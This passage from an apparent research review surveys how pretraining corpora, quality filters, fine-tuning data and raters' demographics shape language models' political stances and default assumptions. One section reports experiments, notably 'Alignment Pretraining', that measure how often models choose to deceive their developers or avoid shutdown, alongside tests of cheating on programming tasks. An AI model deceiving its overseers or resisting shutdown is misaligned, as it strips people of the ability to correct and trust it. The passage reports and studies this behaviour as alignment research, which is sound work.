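The corpora are also too similar to show that a model's stances resemble those of its own training corpus more than those of others. The stances in different corpora have an average correlation of 0.96, and the correlation between the Pile and RefinedWeb is 0.997. Given that figure, Falcon 2, which was trained on RefinedWeb, must have a correlation of between 0.84 and 0.91 with the Pile. The similarity between corpora could explain why models from different developers lean the same way, but the same correlations would appear if the models leaned left for some other reason.

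Olmo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions before any SFT or preference optimisation, which is better evidence that the lean comes from pretraining. The test is still imperfect, because the data used late in pretraining included some instructions with answers. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations do not establish a cause, which would require changing the data and observing the effect.

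### Supreme Court cases and a comparison with the public

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, asked narrower questions about 32 US Supreme Court cases. They had survey answers from at least 1,500 Americans on each case, so they could test whether models resemble their training text more than they resemble the public. In one case, the court ruled against limits on religious gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic, and 77% of Republicans but 29% of Democrats agreed with the ruling.

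The researchers searched five open corpora for documents containing keywords from each court case, such as "lethal injection" and the names of the parties. Llama-3-70B then rated each document's support for the court's decision from 1 to 5. In a sample of at most 80 documents, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.68. Eight models answered each case's question 30 times.

Two first-generation Olmo assistants had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, the corpus they were trained on, and no significant correlation with the survey respondents. This test is more demanding than one based on eight broad policies. Only Llama-3-70B correlated significantly with Democrats, at 0.48, which was statistically indistinguishable from its correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama, an approximation of its training text. A general left-wing lean should have made the other models resemble Democrats too,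 so it does not seem to be the whole explanation.

Some of the doubts about Ceron and colleagues' result apply to this study too. GPT-4o, whose training text OpenAI has not disclosed, also matched Dolma and two similar corpora better than it matched people. A model can therefore match a corpus that it is not known to have learned from. Both studies used language models to judge the documents, and in this one Llama-3-70B was both a judge and one of the models tested. If language models tend to rate documents as supporting the positions the models themselves express, their ratings of a corpus will resemble other models' answers whatever the corpus contains.

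The studies agree that models' stances follow those in pretraining text, but they disagree about fine-tuning data. Ceron and colleagues report correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 between models' stances and those in the fine-tuning data, while Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation. The null result is weak evidence because the SFT data had relevant documents on only 15 of the 32 cases, and the preference data on only 10. With 10 cases, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, which is as high as the stronger of the two correlations with Dolma. The high correlations in the other study are also inconclusive, because Olmo 3's fine-tuning data leans the same way as its pretraining data on every broad policy, so a model that had learned its stances entirely in pretraining would match both.

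### How filters choose whose writing remains

Developers discard much of the web before training, and their choices change whose writing a model learns from. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI filtered web pages for quality using a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages shared on Reddit from ordinary web text. The filter was more likely to keep pages that resembled the first group.

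These model texts already came from a narrow set of writers. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites 2016 figures showing that 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. The people a text mentions can differ from the people who write it. For example, the ten people mentioned most often in English Wikipedia were seven US presidents, two prominent figures in Christianity and Queen Victoria.

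Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. The filter favoured schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas, but each effect was modest. The average quality score rose by 1 point with either a 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with degrees or a doubling of home values. Together, all the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

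Subject mattered more, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than those about food. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by 5 points, which would count against someone describing their own bereavement. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources scored about the same, so a high score did not mean that the text was true.

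*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose creators had described themselves on an "about" page. The researchers had predicted that filters would favour organisations, which can afford editors, but most favoured individuals. One common set of rules on length, repetition and vocabulary, for example, removed 26% of individuals' pages and 28% of organisations'. Filters differed in whether they favoured religious or secular creators. Keeping only the 10% of pages that one language detector rated most clearly English retained 32% of the pages by people who called themselves Christian, while the rules on length and vocabulary removed unusually few pages by atheists and counsellors.

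Geography had a clearer effect. Another language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed languages, and others used names of people, places or products that the detector did not classify as English. Pages from Asia still scored lowest on every language detector after Lucy and colleagues accounted for topic and length. They found no significant link between the scores and a country's GDP. They tested the filters one at a time, but developers combine them, so the results do not show how much of each group's writing reached a particular model.

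### Filters and regional shares in newer corpora

Developers of many open corpora now select pages for educational value. A language model rates a sample of pages, a smaller classifier learns to predict the ratings, and the developer keeps pages that score above a threshold. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, lists several English datasets that developers filtered in this way or for "structured and knowledge-rich content".

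The standard has also spread to other languages. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes an Arabic corpus whose developers used the English rating instructions from the FineWeb-Edu dataset, both as written and in translation. Their classifier predicted the ratings about as well as the English one, scoring 0.48 compared with 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Both often missed the exact rating, though they may be better at the coarser choice of which pages to keep. Models trained on the selected text did better on Arabic benchmarks, which is a good reason to use the filter but does not show that Arabic readers would choose the same pages.

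*Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports that more than 80% of the original Romanian text was at primary- or middle-school level, and that one such filter removed most of the preschool and primary-level text. A plain message of sympathy teaches very little, so it would probably receive a low rating too. A model could then learn more about bereavement from articles explaining it than from people consoling each other.

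Measuring which regions a corpus represents is harder than measuring which languages it contains. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a survey of datasets for language research, identified the country of a dataset's producers for 98% of its records, but the country whose people or culture the dataset represented for only 18%. It warns that a text being in English is weak evidence of which country it represents, since people write English all over the world.

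Image captions give a rough idea of which places pretraining text covers, because several large caption collections come from Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that also supplies much of that text. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found that English captions over-represent the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and under-represent African and South American countries. In Japanese captions, Japan was the most common country. According to *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), in four collections the United States accounted for between 14% and 21% of the captions with an identifiable country. In a fifth collection, the leading country was Iceland, probably because of repeated content or a quirk of collection. These figures describe the places in the captions rather than the people who wrote them, so a British tourist's photograph of Kenya counts towards Kenya.

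### State media in ordinary web pages

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, for five-word sequences from news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, which made such text about 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia. Newspapers, apps and ordinary websites repeat the same phrasing (Princeton SPIA, *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs*, 2026), so removing official news sites from a corpus would leave many copies behind.

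This text could influence some answers far more than its overall share suggests. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched. When someone asks about a leader, the model draws mainly on what it learned from text about that leader.

Waight and colleagues also found signs that commercial models had learned from this material. Given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, the models completed it 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed general web text. Nine human judges compared answers about China's leaders and institutions without knowing which language the model had used. They rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable than the answer to the English one in 75% of comparisons.

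Unlike the two studies of political stances, this one also tested whether the text could cause the difference. The researchers gave Llama 2 further pretraining on as few as 6,400 state-media documents, and nearly 80% of the time its answers to Chinese prompts were then more favourable to the government than the original model's. However, text added at the end of training may have more effect than the same documents scattered through a full corpus.

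Their comparison of 37 countries fits the same explanation. Where the press was less free, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the country's main language than in English. This is only a correlation, and it could have other causes. For example, people who fear punishment may praise their government in their own words, and a search for copied phrases would not find that praise.

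## Experiments that vary the base model and the fine-tuning data

Researchers can test what causes correlations like those Ceron and colleagues found by changing the training text or the starting model, keeping the rest of the training the same, and checking whether the answers change. Few such experiments measure what an assistant assumes about its user. Most measure political stances, preferred words, or how a model acts when it could deceive someone. They can still show which stages of training change a model's values and how easily later stages undo the change.

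### Adding text to pretraining

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further pretrained two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on partisan text. They assembled six collections of similar size: left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist news, and left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political Reddit posts. They gave each model the Political Compass Test and scored its social and economic views from −10 (liberal or left-wing) to 10 (conservative or right-wing). RoBERTa fills gaps in sentences and cannot write replies, so they had it complete "I … with this statement" and compared the total probability it gave to words like "agree" with the total for words like "oppose".

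Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, and news changed it by 0.64. Training on more partisan text, or for longer, did not push the model to either extreme. Later work found that answers to this test depend heavily on wording, which could explain a shift of 0.64 points but is unlikely to explain one of six points.

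Some of the effect remained after further training, and the models still differed slightly in what they treated as offensive. When Feng and colleagues trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa on the same labelled examples of hate speech, the left-leaning versions scored 1 to 2 points higher at recognising hate speech against Black people. The right-leaning versions did slightly better on hate speech against white people.

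Feng and colleagues added their text at the end of pretraining, where it may have an unusually large effect. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added invented articles and stories, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

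The researchers then asked each model questions that described a situation and offered two actions, one of them bad, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. They had written the invented documents around some of these questions and left the others out. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
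|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the difference persisted after the models went through the same SFT and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained with the good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Adding the examples only near the end of pretraining produced most of the benefit with about a tenth as many documents.

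The documents were unusually well targeted, with an average of about 2,800 for each question they matched. Ordinary web text about bereavement would give a much less consistent lesson. Each version of the model was also trained only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Each run took about 20,000 hours of high-end processor time. Contrary to expectation, after SFT and DPO, the model trained on text about AIs behaving badly chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove.

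OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on models about the size of its o4-mini. The models were trained on the documents during midtraining, a stage between the main pretraining and SFT, and then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. On multiple-choice questions like those Tice and colleagues used, which resembled the documents, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On five of seven tests of ordinary chat, it made little difference whether the documents were about good or bad AIs. When the models worked as agents, neither kind of document changed the average score compared with training on no such documents.

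An effect can also disappear during later training on unrelated subjects. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 invented reports in which organisations that considered animal welfare got better results. The reports contained no instruction to care about animals. On a 26-question test of compassion for animals, the model scored 77%, compared with 40% for a model trained on compassionate example answers. The advantage was gone after further training on 5,000 examples of ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

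Comparing the 77% with the 40% is not a fair test of reports against example answers, because the first model learned from about 5.1 million tokens of relevant text and the second from only 0.19 million. SFT trains only on the answers, which were short. The same Gemini model also wrote the reports and graded the test, so it may have favoured phrasing like its own. Neither problem explains why the advantage disappeared.

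*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) puts the assistant's identity and values into the pretraining text, and reports that the resulting models follow a written constitution more closely. In an early version, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and gave them the same SFT as baselines trained on filtered and unfiltered text. The method could also be applied to assumptions about users, for example by adding conversations in which an assistant asks a grieving person what would help.

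### Reward models built from different language models

Christian and colleagues changed the starting model instead of the text. They began with ten leading open reward models, six built from versions of Meta's Llama 3 and four from Google's Gemma 2, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. A reward model can score any answer, including a single word, so the researchers could rank every word and word fragment in a model's vocabulary by its score as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, they had found that a Gemma-based model ranked variations of "Love" first, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, ranked "Freedom" first.

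To find out whether this was part of a pattern, they used a psychologists' dictionary of words about *agency* (achieving one's own goals, as in "success" and "ability") and *communion* (relationships, as in "family" and "friends"). They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. A model that simply gave certain words higher scores, whatever the question, would not have shown this reversal.

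Gemma-based and Llama-based models both favoured communion words over agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, but Gemma-based models did so more strongly. They had an average of five communion words and no agency words in the top ten, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The researchers also tried a dictionary of moral terms, in which sanctity is the category closest to religion. Gemma-based models ranked sanctity words higher as answers to both questions, so this result is weak evidence about whether they valued sanctity more.

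Christian and colleagues then looked for the same lean in the language models that developers had used to build the reward models. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the dictionary's nouns. (The B stands for billions of parameters.) They found the lean both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the pretrained versions, which had not yet had any SFT or preference optimisation.

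They also used the formula that links a starting model, a reward and a trained model in reverse, to calculate what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. In principle this depends on the difference between the logarithms of the two models' probabilities, but that difference can be enormous for words that neither model would ever use. So they weighted it:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability that Gemma gives a word and q the probability that Llama gives it. If Gemma answered "Love" 60% of the time and Llama 10%, the score would be 0.35 × log(0.1/0.6), or about −0.63. A word with probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion would score almost zero, although the ratio between them is far larger. When the researchers scored more than 85,000 words and fragments using the real models, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, above only a formatting mark.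 They then paired each of seven Llama models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, with each of three Gemma models. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairs, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

Public reward models differ in more than their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both on the same preference data with the same settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped narrowing. Each model had moved towards the other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its scores for words like "families".

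In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the difference, and roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed it. Anthropic's released dataset is larger than that, while PRISM is much smaller. But the figure applies to one pair of models and one contrast in values. A reward model built from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and 106,000 pairs did not close the gap between it and either of the others. Two public reward models still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, though their developers had used a training method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

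These comparisons rely on dictionaries compiled by human experts, so no language model had to judge the answers. They can't isolate the effect of pretraining text, because Llama and Gemma also differ in design and in their developers' later training, and the controlled runs began after that later training. Pretraining is the most likely source of the lean, since the pretrained versions also show it, but the comparisons don't identify which documents were responsible. Christian and colleagues also didn't train assistants with their reward models, so it is unknown how much of the lean would reach a user.

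### How SFT changes a model's stances

Bhatia and colleagues followed models through the later stages of training. They started with four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They trained each one with SFT on either WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, or Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that an OpenAI model generated from 175 examples written by people.

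At regular points in training, the researchers asked each model 550 questions adapted from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and religion. The model gave five free-form answers to each question. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these estimates. They define a stance's *drift* as its average probability after a stage of training minus its average probability before.

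Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. The WildChat change was nearly complete after 9% of training, or roughly 70,000 example conversations. The researchers saved their first checkpoint at about that point, so the change may have happened even sooner.

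The two datasets differ in the same way as the models trained on them. Of the WildChat conversations that resembled the test questions, 72% were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral conversations and found that 62% were closer to refusals than to balanced discussions. They attribute this to GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the answers and often declined to take sides. People use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach views on immigration, but a model trained on them also picks up the habits of the assistant that wrote the answers.

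There is evidence that SFT has a similar influence on much larger models. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the public versions. The SFT-only and public versions scored similarly on tests for behaviours such as refusing harmless requests, answering harmful ones and cheating on programming tasks. The researchers concluded that pretraining and SFT together account for most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour. They cautioned that this may not apply to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini, and they did not test the models' assumptions about users.

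In a follow-up, Google DeepMind tested whether particular habits came from the prompts or the example answers. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and trained the same Gemini 3 Flash base model on each of four sets of answers: Olmo's originals and new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The model doubted that the year was really 2026 after training on Gemini's answers but not after training on Olmo's, even though the prompts were the same. Another habit, expressing distress when a user repeatedly said the model was wrong, became weaker with the Olmo prompts regardless of which model had written the answers. It was weaker still in a model that started from Olmo's own base model, so pretraining appeared to matter too.

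The follow-up also found that replacing the examples that showed a habit worked better than deleting them. Only 734 of the 10,000 prompts led to answers that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's eliminated the doubts about the year, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect, apparently because the model inferred the habit from the rest of Gemini's answers. If assumptions about users behave the same way, an assistant might still write secular condolences after a developer deleted every one from the SFT data. Adding condolences of other kinds would be more promising.

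### Preference pairs that differ in values

Bhatia and colleagues next tried three preference-optimisation methods: DPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method called PPO, and SimPO, a relative of DPO that does not use a reference model. Standard preference data usually changed the models' stances little. On abortion, for example, the supportive share rose by between 5 and 11 points, though SimPO raised it by 27 points on climate change.

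The researchers then tested whether the changes were small because the chosen and rejected answers expressed such similar values. They had a larger Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They marked the supporting answers as preferred in one set of runs and the opposing answers as preferred in the other, keeping everything else the same.

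For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supporting answers were preferred. When the opposing answers were preferred, support fell by 6. Both runs began from the same model, so the effect of switching the labels is the difference between the two drifts:

0.53 − (−0.06) = 0.59, or 59 percentage points

The same calculation gives 21 points for SimPO and 2 for PPO. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, may also have contributed, because it was 20 times as high for DPO as for SimPO and PPO. They reasonably took these settings from earlier work on each method, but this means that the figures can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of its settings.

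PPO also had a much larger effect after SFT on Alpaca, raising opposition to immigration by 37 points when the opposing answers were preferred. This result needs checking, because the paper reports identical drifts for a Llama model and a Qwen model, presumably through a copying error. If the result is right for either model, PPO does not always preserve what a model learned in SFT.

The researchers also argue that DPO strengthens stances the SFT model already takes but only partly instils ones it rarely takes. Their results on abortion are hard to reconcile with this. After SFT on WildChat, the Llama model gave mostly neutral answers, yet DPO raised support by 84 points or opposition by 90, depending on the labels. The starting model still made a difference, as the table shows. Its figures are percentage-point rises in whichever stance the preferred answers took.

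| Topic | Llama 3 3B, towards support | Qwen 3 4B, towards support | Llama 3 3B, towards opposition | Qwen 3 4B, towards opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 84 | 85 | 90 | 62 |
| Progressive economic policy | 77 | 75 | 63 | 23 |
| Immigration | 53 | 56 | 46 | 16 |
| Action on climate change | 44 | 37 | 57 | 8 |

Both models were trained on the same SFT data and preference pairs. They moved by similar amounts towards support, but Qwen moved much less towards opposition, seemingly because of something in its base model. The size of this effect is uncertain because there was only one run per model, but the difference was in the same direction on all four topics.

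GPT-4o labeled the stances in these results. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with its labels 92% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label for 93% of a much larger set. Agreement between judges doesn't guarantee that the question they were given made sense. On the topic "racism", DPO with the opposing answers preferred raised opposition by 15 points but also raised support by 18, probably because the judge sometimes counted support for measures against racism as support for racism. This confusion is less likely with immigration and abortion.

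### Which stage has the last word

Christian and colleagues found that values from the base model can survive tens of thousands of preference pairs, while Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT can change a model's stances almost at once. These results are compatible if later training mainly changes how a model treats the subjects its examples cover. WildChat and Alpaca contain many conversations about politics, and their answers tend to take the same kind of position. Raters seldom have to choose between freedom and love in ordinary preference pairs, so those pairs do little to change how a reward model ranks the two. Tice and colleagues used SFT data with 150,000 safety examples, but most concerned harmful requests from users, and the models still differed afterwards in how they handled chances to deceive or gain power.

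Ryan and colleagues explained the Starling assistant's ranking of countries in a similar way. But this account does not explain why instructions that had nothing to do with animals erased compassion for animals. One possible reason is that 3,000 documents affect a model less deeply than the billions of tokens that Tice and colleagues added throughout pretraining, so almost any further training can remove the effect.

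Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many different characters in pretraining, and that later training selects one of them as the assistant and refines it. On this view, a few thousand example answers can quickly change a model's behavior a great deal because the model already knows how each kind of character talks. The theory would also explain why deleting examples of a habit can fail to remove it, since the remaining examples still point to the same character. But it does not specify which character a given set of examples will select, so it is more useful for explaining these results than for predicting new ones.

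The findings suggest looking first at the SFT data to explain how an assistant answers "I'm struggling with a loss". If the data contains many replies to bereaved people, the people or models that wrote them probably set the default. If it contains hardly any, the default more likely comes from the base model, or from the general manner of the assistant that wrote the other examples. Preference data would have much effect only if raters often chose between secular and religious replies and fairly consistently preferred one kind. No experiment described here has tested this case directly.

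Size alone does not seem to make the base model matter less, since the contrast between "Freedom" and "Love" was larger in bigger models, up to 70 billion parameters. But companies train leading assistants on far more data after pretraining than these experiments used. That training includes long periods of reinforcement learning, which neither Bhatia and colleagues nor Tice and colleagues studied. OpenAI included a version of reinforcement learning and found that it mattered more on chat and agent tests than the documents the model had been trained on beforehand.

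Even the Gemini result does not rule out that reinforcement learning matters indirectly, through SFT answers written by an earlier assistant that was trained with it. The DeepMind researchers recommend training the desired behaviour into one model, then using its answers to teach the next.

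## Studies that vary who gives the feedback

Raters' own preferences can shape an assistant's defaults only if different people judge the same answers differently and models trained on their judgments behave differently. The experiments on base models and fine-tuning data changed the text, the model or the labels, but not the people giving the feedback. Several other studies have compared people's judgments, and a few have also trained models on those judgments.

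### One panel choosing for everyone

Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM to record who likes which answers. Its 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations in November and December 2023. Each person first completed a survey about their background and what they wanted from an AI model. The researchers then asked for six conversations: two on any subject, two on a topic related to the person's values, and two on something people in their community disagree about. Up to four models replied to the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", scored from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model continued the conversation.

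Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave participants no guidance on what makes a good reply, unlike OpenAI with its InstructGPT annotators, so the scores reflect the participants' own standards. In the survey, participants largely agreed on the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, rating each between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided over whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

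The researchers then simulated a few people choosing a model for everybody. They drew panels at random from the US participants, whom they had recruited to resemble the census in age, gender and ethnicity, and found the model that each panel rated highest. They measured how well that model suited all the US participants, using its average rating and how often people had preferred it to the other models they saw. Some panels were mixed and had 10, 20, 50 or 100 members. Others had 100 members who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over.

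Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that suited people badly, and panels drawn from one group tended to choose models that suited outsiders less well. Panels of 100 men, for example, did worse for the whole sample than mixed panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people seemed to do better than mixed ones for the whole sample but worse for participants who were not white, so a developer who looked only at the average would have counted them as an improvement. They probably did better overall because most of the sample was white, so an all-white panel identified the majority's favourite more reliably.

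No panel could have satisfied everyone. When the most popular model in the US sample was among the four a participant saw, it was their first choice only 45% of the time, compared with about 25% if they had chosen at random.

The simulation trained no models, and the panels only chose between finished ones. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so differences in scores could come from what people discussed as well as what they liked. Kirk and colleagues found that both the topic and the raters' region affected how the models ranked.

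A larger dataset, HUMAINE, has 174,000 votes on 33 models, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026). *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because some groups cast few votes. In the part of the data that *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* analyses, the smallest ethnic group cast 1,392 votes on 15 models, or about 13 for each possible pair.

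Asking raters to judge on behalf of a typical user may not remove such differences. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) asked crowdworkers how a content-moderation system should treat one sentence compared with another. The answers varied with age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity, both when people gave their own opinion and when they estimated the average American's. Raters can therefore differ in what they assume about other people as well as in their own tastes. For example, a secular rater and a religious one may make different guesses about what most grieving people want.

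### How groups rated the same replies

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, drew every rater's material from the same pool to avoid the problem of differing topics. The pool had 1,761 prompts with replies, all related to gender. They recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five replies, and each reply had about three raters.

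A small model without safety training wrote the replies. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality, so the replies expressed a range of values. In standard preference data, Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in a pair often expressed nearly the same values. Raters indicated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that a reply was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, helpful, or stereotyped about gender.

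Ali and colleagues report that men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did. This is presumably a difference in odds, because the figure comes from an ordinal regression, which estimates the odds of giving a higher rating while holding the rater's other characteristics constant. For a rating that half of the comparison group would give or exceed, the last column of the table shows the share of the other group that would do the same.

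| Raters | Compared with | Quality rated | Change in odds of a higher rating | Share giving it, if 50% of the comparison group do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | −18% | 45% |
| Men | Women | Gender stereotyping | −21% | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% | 56% |
| Black people | White people | Emotional awareness | +44% | 59% |
| Black people | White people | Sensitivity and openness | +58% | 61% |
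| People aged 51–60 | People aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | −41% | 37% |

These gaps are real, but the groups' ratings overlap a great deal. If 50% of the women call a reply toxic, so do 45% of the men.

### Models trained on each group's ratings

The researchers next trained models on the ratings, using DPO. They compared training on women's ratings with training on men's, liberals' with conservatives', and White people's with Black people's. The two groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings. The researchers repeated the training on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, used GPT-4o-mini to score the models' replies, and pooled the results.

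Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White people's ratings scored about 5 points higher than those trained on Black people's. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Each effect seemed limited to the quality the group had rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings had no detectable effect on emotional awareness.

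Two of these results seem backwards at first, because conservatives and Black people had given higher ratings for emotional awareness. One explanation is that models learn more from strict raters. If a group calls nearly every reply emotionally aware, its ratings do little to separate good replies from bad ones. The toxicity result fits this, since women had called more replies toxic.

The difference in scores could also come from the judge, GPT-4o-mini. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but if it rates emotional awareness more as liberal and White raters do, models trained on their ratings will score higher whatever other people think. The experiment is good evidence that changing the raters changes the model, but it does not establish that one group's ratings produced a better assistant, or that a Black user would prefer the model trained on White people's ratings. The comparison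 of Black and White raters also uses little data. The study had 138 Black participants with five ratings each, so neither group can have contributed more than 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

Other choices in the training had larger effects on toxicity than the raters' gender did.

| Choice | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 3.5 points |
| A five-point scale instead of a two-point one | 4.4 points |
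| Every rating kept, instead of a majority vote | 8.4 points |
| DPO instead of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method | 13.9 points |

The effect of the scale is only slightly larger than that of gender, and part of it may come from the amount of data, because Ali and colleagues created the two-point scale from raters' five-point ratings by merging the points on each side and dropping the neutral ratings.

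The amount of data also matters for the majority vote, because keeping every rating gives a model about three times as many examples as keeping one per reply. But it cannot fully explain the difference, because averaging the ratings also leaves one per reply, and it reduced toxicity by 22.9 points relative to an untrained model, almost as much as the 24.2 points from keeping every rating. A majority vote reduced toxicity by 15.8 points, and using only the first rater's judgment reduced it by 14.6. Training on the replies that all raters scored identically reduced it by 3.9 points, though only about 15% of replies met that condition.

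Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters is informative and that discarding it suppresses minority views. The advice to keep every rating is sound. But averaging also cancels out random errors, so it would help even if all the raters shared one opinion and some had clicked carelessly. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much of the disagreement reflects different values.

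### Agreement within a group

If gender, politics or ethnicity were a good guide to people's values, members of the same group should largely agree. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means that raters always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more than they would if someone shuffled their ratings among the replies. Alpha was 0.33 for conservatives, 0.35 for White people, 0.38 for both women and men, 0.39 for liberals and 0.44 for Black people. Liberals who rated the same reply therefore disagreed about 61% as much as they would have by chance. The differences between groups may mean little, because the researchers assigned replies at random and probably only about 100 replies had two or more Black raters.

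Knowing that a rater is liberal thus does little to help predict how that person will rate a particular reply. A developer who hires equal numbers of liberals and conservatives will get more balanced averages but could still miss most of the variation between people. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to predict individual ratings with a fine-tuned Llama model, in which giving the model each annotator's demographics did not help. The paper's hypothesis is that a model designed around demographic groups can do better, so the failure may partly reflect how the Llama model used the information.

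A low alpha also cannot show whether members of a group hold different values or rate carelessly, because it never compares two ratings by the same person.

### Advice on everyday dilemmas

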